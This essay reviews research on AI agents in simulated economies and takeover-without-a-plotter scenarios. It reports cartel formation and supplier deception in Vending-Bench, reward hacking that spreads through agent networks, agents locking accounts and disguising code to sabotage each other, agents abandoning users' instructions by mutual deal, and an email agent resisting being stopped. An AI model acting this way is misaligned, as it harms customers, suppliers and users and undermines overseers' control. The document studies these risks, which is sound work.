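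Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In one game, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it to a competitor and calling it market stabilisation. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices. This is a modest kind of power-seeking, and wanting a larger bank balance is enough to explain it.

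In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally prone to collude would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported no collusion among three newer models in four Arena games. All three earned less against rivals than alone. GPT-6 Sol, for example, averaged $10,530 against rivals and $14,428 alone.

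All three did deceive their suppliers, however. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An agent with no rivals also profits from cheating its suppliers, so competition with other AI agents isn't needed to explain this. The instruction or the training seems more likely to be responsible.

Training may affect whether agents collude and deceive. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier models and found no deception by it, but it also made less money. Petersson links the lower earnings to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. If that training also taught earlier models to deceive suppliers, removing it could explain both the lower earnings and the lack of deception. This is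 only a guess, because Anthropic may have changed much else between the models.

A further problem is that the models sometimes know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer's refund because the customer wasn't real. It is unclear whether it would treat a real customer better.

*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the production web, because its agents run businesses in a simulated supply chain. Many of the businesses went bankrupt through ordinary coordination failures. Agents that lost money then chose different tools to try to recover, often harmful ones, including activity on the dark web. The losses came from the agents' interaction, and they became a motive because the agents had been instructed to make money. The agents could choose the harmful tools only because the experimenters had made them available, but real businesses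 in trouble also have illegal options.

### Models tuned to win

In the production web, developers tune management software for business results. El and Zou (2025) tested a small version of that step in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who chose between two messages at a time. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages, then compared them with the untrained versions. GPT-4o judged whether each message was harmful.

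They tried two training methods. The table gives the results for the one that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
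| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the models made false statements more often after tuning, even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. The instruction was the same before and after, and a model never saw its rival's messages, so neither the instruction nor interaction between the agents can explain the increase. That leaves the tuning as the explanation. It didn't reward lying as such, and a model can lie more often after this training without any aim beyond writing the next message.

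El and Zou describe this as success gained by sacrificing alignment, which fits some of the cases better than others. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no additional customers. Llama's social media posts won more often and became more truthful. The increases in misaligned behavior are also small in absolute terms, except in Qwen's posts, where false claims nearly tripled. El and Zou compare each model before and after training, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning itself rather than from what the audience liked.

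Like the simulated customers, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them 56% of the time across 925 pairs. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to use such a model without knowing about or wanting the extra falsehoods. But selection for approval doesn't always make a model worse, as Sharma and colleagues' test on Claude's answers showed. The effect probably depends on what the audience can check.

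### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the best test of interaction between agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit honest work that failed, report the faulty test, or break the instructions by writing code just to get past it.

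When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models received no further training during the experiment.

Part of the effect came from the instructions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members that didn't receive it cheated in 4 of 68. A manager could easily write such a sentence without meaning to encourage cheating.

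Examples also increased cheating. With GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Vaid's evidence suggests that the example may have shown agents both that the group tolerated cheating and how to do it. Agents copied the same code less often when the record marked it as rejected, which suggests that permission mattered. But most of them still copied it, which suggests that they also needed the method.

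Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. After one round 11% of the others were cheating, and three rounds later 30% were. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Then the agents moved on to a second problem, and all 3,055 of them followed the rule. The cheating had spread through the network without leaving a lasting inclination to cheat. In another experiment, cheating did carry over within a single conversation. On the second problem, 70% of agents cheated if the record for the first contained an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if that record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for an empty record.

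This is close to what a catastrophe without a plotter would require, since a harmful practice can spread among agents that have no lasting interest in it. But if the practice is stored in the shared record, it seems to persist only while somebody maintains the record and keeps showing it to new agents. A company that reuses its old code and past decisions would do this routinely.

Claude Opus 5.5 did not join in the cheating, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study a slightly older Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that doesn't cheat in one situation may still cheat in another.

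Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also start cheating on their own. The technology site tbreak describes a case study in which Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the program that checked the proofs, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining open problems within 27 minutes. Other agents, without human prompting, checked the fakes, complained about them and refused to take part. Some copies of the same model cheated while others objected, which is striking even though a case study has no comparison group.

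Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes worse cases from real companies, including one in which a group of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. Anderson concludes that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group. Anderson also concludes that rogue groups may tend to have ambitious goals, which would make them more like a plotter than Vaid's networks were.

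### Copies that get in each other's way

Real agents can also compete for a shared resource in ways that leave everyone worse off. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to run jobs through a shared system that could handle only a limited number. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

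Each agent was only trying to get its own work done. Anthropic thinks the agents' similarity makes such failures worse, because copies of one model in the same situation tend to do the same thing at the same moment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all stopped cooperating at once. In another of Anthropic's tests, though, three to eight agents selling the same product used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny, without private messages. Their similarity helped them keep prices up at buyers' expense.

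Anthropic also tested what happens when instructions conflict. It ordered three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, agents took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another. They locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own programs.

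A temporary task objective was enough to make the agents defend their work by force and deception. This is relevant to the production web's well-defended facilities, which are hard to explain without a takeover goal. However, the agents were defending their work against other agents, and in many of the runs that ended peacefully they apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to intervene, which is the opposite of what the firms in the story do.

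More capable models didn't always fight less, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, while runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement. This gives some support to the view that bargaining improves along with other abilities. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. To keep the peace, the losers accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions. Most users would probably approve in this case, but a deal between AI systems can also leave out the people they represent.

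### When somebody tries to correct it

In most of the scenarios, the harm has to continue for years after people notice it. Several of these experiments included some kind of correction, with mixed results.

Asking a model whether it will collude may not help much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. Forbidding collusion may not work either. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of AI-run firms divided markets between them. A ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. This fits Critch's advice to look for remedies in the rules that surround the agents, and suggests that such remedies can work, at least where someone can detect the collusion.

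Vaid tried several corrections. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing those cheats, nearly all marked as rejected. Telling agents that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater present, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one, and 2 when there were two. But when the warning came after the system had already accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated.

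In the DeepMind case, the agents' complaints had no effect because nobody was monitoring the complaint box, as skybrian points out in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, a forum post that quotes the paper. A person who read the complaints could presumably have fixed the proof checker.

The owners of Andon Labs' real businesses were watching them. Its café in Stockholm lost money for several months under Gemini, which once agreed to give a customer a 99% discount, and the company replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. Petersson's account gives no sign that the switch was difficult. But the owners were losing their own money. An owner whose agent overcharges customers or cheats suppliers has much less reason to look closely, as would a firm using up somebody else's water.

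Responsibility can also be hard to assign. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices, but DeepSeek, which charged slightly less, took the largest share of the extra profit. A regulator would have to decide whether to act against the firm using Gemini or the one using DeepSeek.

In the pricing games, the instructions never changed and customers could always refuse to buy, so the games can't show whether firms would keep trading with each other after their customers had gone, or whether the agents would ignore owners who changed their minds. The second question seems fairly easy to test. An experimenter could wait until prices settled near the monopoly level, tell only some of the agents that their owners now wanted to charge less, and see whether those agents obeyed.

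## Do these scenarios escape the objection that AI systems are too inconsistent to scheme?

Many of the agents in these experiments, including those in Vaid's networks, behaved badly in one setting and well in the next. This supports the objection that AI systems are too inconsistent to scheme, which has two premises. The first is that a scheming system has to keep the same aim across many tasks, conversations and copies, because it hides the aim in some of them to serve it in others. The second is that AI systems' misbehaviour depends heavily on context, so a system that deceives its user today may have a different aim tomorrow, or none. If both premises are true, a catastrophe caused by scheming is unlikely.

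That conclusion doesn't yet count against the production web or gradual disempowerment. A critic could extend it to them by arguing that inconsistent systems can't hold a takeover goal for years, that they can't do long and complicated work well enough to push people out of the economy, or that their errors point in all directions and cancel out. These arguments are separate, and a scenario can be vulnerable to one but not another.

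### How random the errors are

Stories about misaligned superintelligence usually assume that a very intelligent system will also be very consistent. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called this consistency "supercoherence" and doubted that it comes with intelligence, since people are the most intelligent animals and still undermine their own plans and change their objectives. He also asked one group of people to judge the intelligence of various AI models, humans, animals and organisations, and a separate group to judge their coherence. Those judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent.

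Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on AI models directly. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into a steady part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the intended one, and variance measures how much results scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no common direction.

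Suppose a builder's software should order 100 bags of cement. If it always orders 103, its error-incoherence is 0. If it orders 97 half the time and 103 the other half, its average order is right, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1. If its orders average 101 with a standard deviation of 2, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8.

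The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as how a model would react if someone wanted to disconnect it. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Hard questions often lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median had a larger random share, although they were about as accurate. Models might wander when they think for a long time. Or the questions might explain the result, if a long argument can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one can.

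The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. On easy questions, a smaller share of their errors was random, but on the hardest questions that share stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, they learned to aim for the lowest point faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

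The result most relevant to scheming came from Claude Sonnet 4, which gave a different answer to a question about disconnection in nearly every sample. A system that secretly wanted to stay switched on would have good reason to settle on one reassuring answer. In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden goal. Their example is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

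*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) objects mainly to measuring incoherence as a ratio, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely incoherent, though it hardly ever goes wrong, while a rock would be perfectly coherent. The ratio can also rise while behaviour becomes steadier. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, and a large model has 1 and 0.5. The ratio rises from 10% to 33%, but the large model's variance is half as large, so it would be better suited to carrying out a long plan.

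RobertM also read the results on model size differently. In most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones, and a failure caused by lack of ability is little evidence of what a capable model would try to do. One of the researchers replied that some of these points were right and that parts of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, and suggested a more exact name, "cross-sample error-consistency". The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

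The objection is about whether a system pursues the same aim across different tasks, but the study's experiments compared repeated attempts at the same task. A model could answer each question identically thirty times without having any aim that carries over between questions, and a model with one constant aim could still phrase its answers differently every time. The study is good evidence that models from 2025 often failed in random ways on long tasks, but much weaker evidence that later models could not scheme.

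### Holding a takeover goal

Scenarios without a single plotter escape this part of the objection for most of their course because they don't assume a takeover goal. Most of the AI systems in them need only task objectives, which their owners can give them again each day.

The evidence for randomness may even make these scenarios more important relative to the classic stories. Hägele and colleagues divide the steady part of a model's error in two. One part is the average gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded. The other is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. The researchers thought the second gap was small in their own tasks, since a multiple-choice question has a right answer and a program either passes its tests or fails them. But they worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, the second gap will dominate as more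 capable models make fewer errors of the other kinds.

The management software in the production web has a badly specified reward, and a more reliable model would follow that reward more closely. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals, although their paper is best known as an argument against fearing AI systems that pursue goals consistently.

The production web scenario escapes the objection less completely near its end, when people try to stop the firms. If dependence and competition aren't enough to keep the factories running, the software itself has to resist, year after year, in every copy that somebody might order to shut down. Critics can fairly say that inconsistent systems would not manage this. The same criticism applies much earlier in version 1d, in which automated organisations deceive people and disarm governments.

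### Doing steady work

These scenarios do not escape the part of the objection that concerns competence. They don't need AI systems with a takeover goal, as the classic stories do, but they still need systems that work reliably. In the production web, automated companies have to outcompete companies run by people. If random errors accumulate as tasks get longer, an automated company may miss deliveries, run out of cash and lose the market to its human competitors, and the scenario would then stop near its beginning.

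The best-known measure of how well AI models handle long tasks is the time horizon, produced by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would reach a working month of 167 hours in nine or ten months, and a working year in just under two years.

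The trend is more certain than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

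Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always require the same improvement in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take people with how hard they are for 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but it doesn't diminish the recent progress in the same way, since horizons were above 30 minutes throughout that period.

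A horizon of 27 hours means that a model can replace 27 hours of human labour with a 50% success rate, as one of the measure's creators explained in a note for METR (2026). It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 27 hours, since models usually finish much faster than people do. Nor does it mean that an owner can safely give the model any task of that length. Some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and the tasks used to measure horizons are self-contained, whereas most human projects that take months involve working with others. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. For using a computer by sight, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Those figures are old, but firms that build factories and mine gravel will need more than software skills.

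The 50% success rate matters less if somebody can tell when the work has failed. A company that needed to complete ten such tasks in a row, with no second attempts, would succeed about one time in a thousand. If it could spot each failure and start again, it would have a 97% chance of completing a given task within five attempts. This assumes that failures are independent, which is roughly true when a large share of the error is random. Errors like those Hägele and colleagues found are therefore the easiest to fix by repetition, provided that the failed attempt did no damage and its failure is obvious.

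Running a company involves many decisions whose failure isn't obvious for years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests that depended more on judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is much like managing a steelworks, but choosing what to build next may be more like these tasks than like repairing a program.

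Evidence from real workplaces supports this too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports some of the figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers work inside the company. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

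Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the length of real tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. The published ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. For the same models, extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 to 41 times longer. That gap is too large to ignore, even though real projects include some tasks that nobody could complete, which would make the workplace figures look worse, and Naam had little data from Anthropic.

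Most employees couldn't run a steelworks alone for a year either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project could finish in two hours. Companies get a lot of work from such people by dividing it into small pieces, writing things down and checking results. An automated company could do the same, so its AI systems might need a time horizon much shorter than the life of the company. Somebody would still have to divide up the work and notice when the pieces don't fit together.

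How competent AI systems need to be also depends on who is trying to stop them. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov (2026) argues that most stories about artificial superintelligence (ASI) need a brilliant machine because they assume fairly competent human opponents, and that less capable systems could succeed against weaker ones. Kendiukhov imagines systems only slightly better than people in the relevant fields. They work with human sympathisers, partly in public, to develop a dangerous virus, while the people who could stop them are busy, unconvinced or involved themselves.

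Kendiukhov's post compares this to the production web, but the systems in the post may have obviously bad goals, and they would still need enough consistency to pursue them. The argument transfers best to the steps where boards and regulators lose control, since inattentive regulators make those steps easier. It transfers badly to production, because a careless government doesn't make a power station easier to run, and rival companies may be less careless than the government.

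One commenter added that incompetence everywhere would also slow AI development, which depends on chip factories, research laboratories and many other things working properly. The commenter imagined an internet so full of scams, bad code and hidden back doors that people returned to paper and mostly stopped making chips. AI systems that incompetent could do enormous damage, but they would probably ruin the automated economy before it could replace the human one. The production web scenario requires AI systems good enough to keep the supply chain working, overseen by people who are too bad at their job to notice where it leads.

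This part of the objection therefore mainly limits how soon these scenarios could happen. Current systems can't reliably run a large company for a year, but the trend gives no reason to think that AI systems never will. Systems that could do so would also weaken the objection to scheming, because carrying out a year-long business plan takes much of the same steadiness as a year-long secret one. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that AI companies are trying hard to build this ability. Having it still isn't the same as having an aim of one's own, since an employee can follow a company's plan for a year and have no plan for the year after that.

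### Errors that cancel out

If a thousand companies use software whose errors are random, about half will buy too much gravel and half too little, so the total will be close to what their owners wanted. Random errors alone would therefore not push the economy in any steady direction, let alone toward people losing their farmland.

This works for gravel because one company's excess can make up for another's shortage. It doesn't work for harms that nobody can offset. If a careless factory poisons a lake, an unusually clean factory doesn't undo the damage. Errors also don't cancel when one sets off the next. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* refers to the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of tightly coupled systems, whose parts depend so closely on each other that a fault can spread before anyone intervenes. Critch suggests that building such a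 system is itself an agent-agnostic process, because people often patch its problems by adding more tight connections. An automated economy of this kind could suffer a terrible accident without any steady error. That would be a catastrophe without a plotter, but not the slow slide in the production web and gradual disempowerment scenarios.

For a slow slide, the errors have to add up, and selection can make them do so. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each firm departs from its owners' wishes by some amount, which is positive if it cuts corners they would rather it didn't and negative if it is more scrupulous than they asked. Across all firms, the departures are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Cutting corners raises profits, so the firms above zero are the more profitable half, and they survive. New firms copy the survivors and replace the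 rest.

The survivors' average departure is √(2/π), or about 0.8. The next round's average depends on how much of that departure carries over to the next round of firms. If half of it comes from something that lasts and can be copied, the average moves by half of 0.8, or 0.4. If new variation keeps the spread the same, the average moves by another 0.4 each round. After ten rounds the average firm departs by 4, as far as only about one firm in 30,000 did at the start. If firms instead draw their errors afresh each round, the survivors were just lucky, and the next round's average returns to zero.

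| Assumption | What happens to the average |
|---|---|
| Errors drawn afresh each round | It stays at 0 |
| Half of the departure is passed on | It moves 0.4 a round |
| All of it is passed on | It moves 0.8 a round |
| Half is passed on, and the correlation between departures and profit is only 0.25 | It moves 0.1 a round |
| Half is passed on, and owners undo a fifth of the total after each round | It rises towards 1.6 and stops there |

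Selection therefore needs profitable departures from what the owners wanted and something that preserves those departures, such as a charter, a tuned model or a business routine. The systems that do the daily work don't need better memory. In the last row, regular correction limits the drift but doesn't restore what the owners wanted. The board of the automated chief executive removed that limit when it cancelled its check-ins. If customers or courts punished firms for cutting corners, selection would push the average the other way.

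Random errors can also turn into lasting ones. If someone keeps what works and discards the rest, behaviour that had no direction can gain a steady one. Suppose one session of a company's software, by chance, words a contract in a way that hides a fee from the customer, and wouldn't do it again. The contract earns more than usual, so the company makes it the template for every later session. El and Zou's training on winning messages worked similarly.

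Companies also have good reasons to remove randomness. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to the same question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. If 90% of a program's error is random and 10% is steady, asking it the same question 32 times and averaging the recommendations reduces the random part to about 3% of the original error and leaves the steady part at 10%. Most of the remaining error is then in one direction. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for actions, because nobody can take back the first attempt, but a company can average the advice before acting on it.

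Something similar happens without deliberate averaging when a thousand companies use copies of one model. The copies' random errors largely cancel in the total, but their shared error remains, and even a small shared error could matter a great deal across an economy. It would then take less selection to move the firms in one direction, because they would already lean the same way.

### Consistency in the institution

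A critic could reply that these scenarios still require consistency, just not from the model. Instead of a model holding the same goal for years, the charter, the template or the company has to keep influencing decisions in the same direction long enough to displace people. The scenario is no more likely just because the consistency comes from something other than an AI system.

The reply is right that these scenarios still require consistency. But institutions already have enough of it, even though their employees forget things, disagree and leave. They also don't need to be consistent in everything. A commenter on RobertM's post considered Google less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. Its departments may work against each other while the company keeps selling advertisements. A firm in the production web likewise mainly needs to be consistent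 about producing and selling. This is much less than a schemer needs, because the firm doesn't have to hide anything or connect what it does today with a plan to seize power.

Moving the requirement from models to institutions would still be good news if institutions were easier to inspect and correct. Whether they are depends on where the departure is. A charter is easy to read and rewrite. A business routine is harder to find because it may be spread across old contracts, saved notes and code in thousands of files, and nobody may know which line matters. A tuned model is the hardest to inspect because its owner has to discover unwanted tendencies by testing and remove them by retraining.

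Correction can also push the problem towards the places where it is hardest to see. If directors remove every harmful sentence from the charter but never test the model, the firms that gain from cutting corners will increasingly be those whose models do it. The owners would have an excellent charter and the same average departure as before. (They could avoid this by checking what the firm does to the river, rather than what its documents say.)

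People may see a problem and still be unable to fix it. Critch's post cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* on how society gets stuck in bad arrangements. By "stuck", Critch means that an arrangement survives people's attempts to get out of it. An example is a board that leaves a harmful charter alone because it fears its rivals.

Kendiukhov expects institutions to do even worse than this. Kendiukhov lists the possibility that companies don't use alignment techniques because the techniques raise costs by 2%. Competition would hardly force companies to refuse them, since by the growth-share formula, an owner who reinvested 2% less than average would still have about 83% of their original share after the economy had grown 10,000 times larger. A company that refused would be making an easily avoidable bad choice, and Kendiukhov argues that people make many such choices.

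Kendiukhov's evidence comes from AI companies. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of a reward, and a model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment gave an AI agent access to her email, and it began deleting messages despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer and shut it down. Both cases show that institutions can be embarrassingly careless. But they don't show that institutions can't correct themselves, because somebody recognised the fault once they looked, and nobody benefited from leaving it alone.

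A participant in the discussion of Kendiukhov's post hoped for a severely damaging near miss that would make organisations much more careful. An accident at a nuclear plant run by a distracted AI system might have that effect. A steady loss of farmland, spread over thirty years and a thousand profitable firms, might not, because there may never be a point at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.
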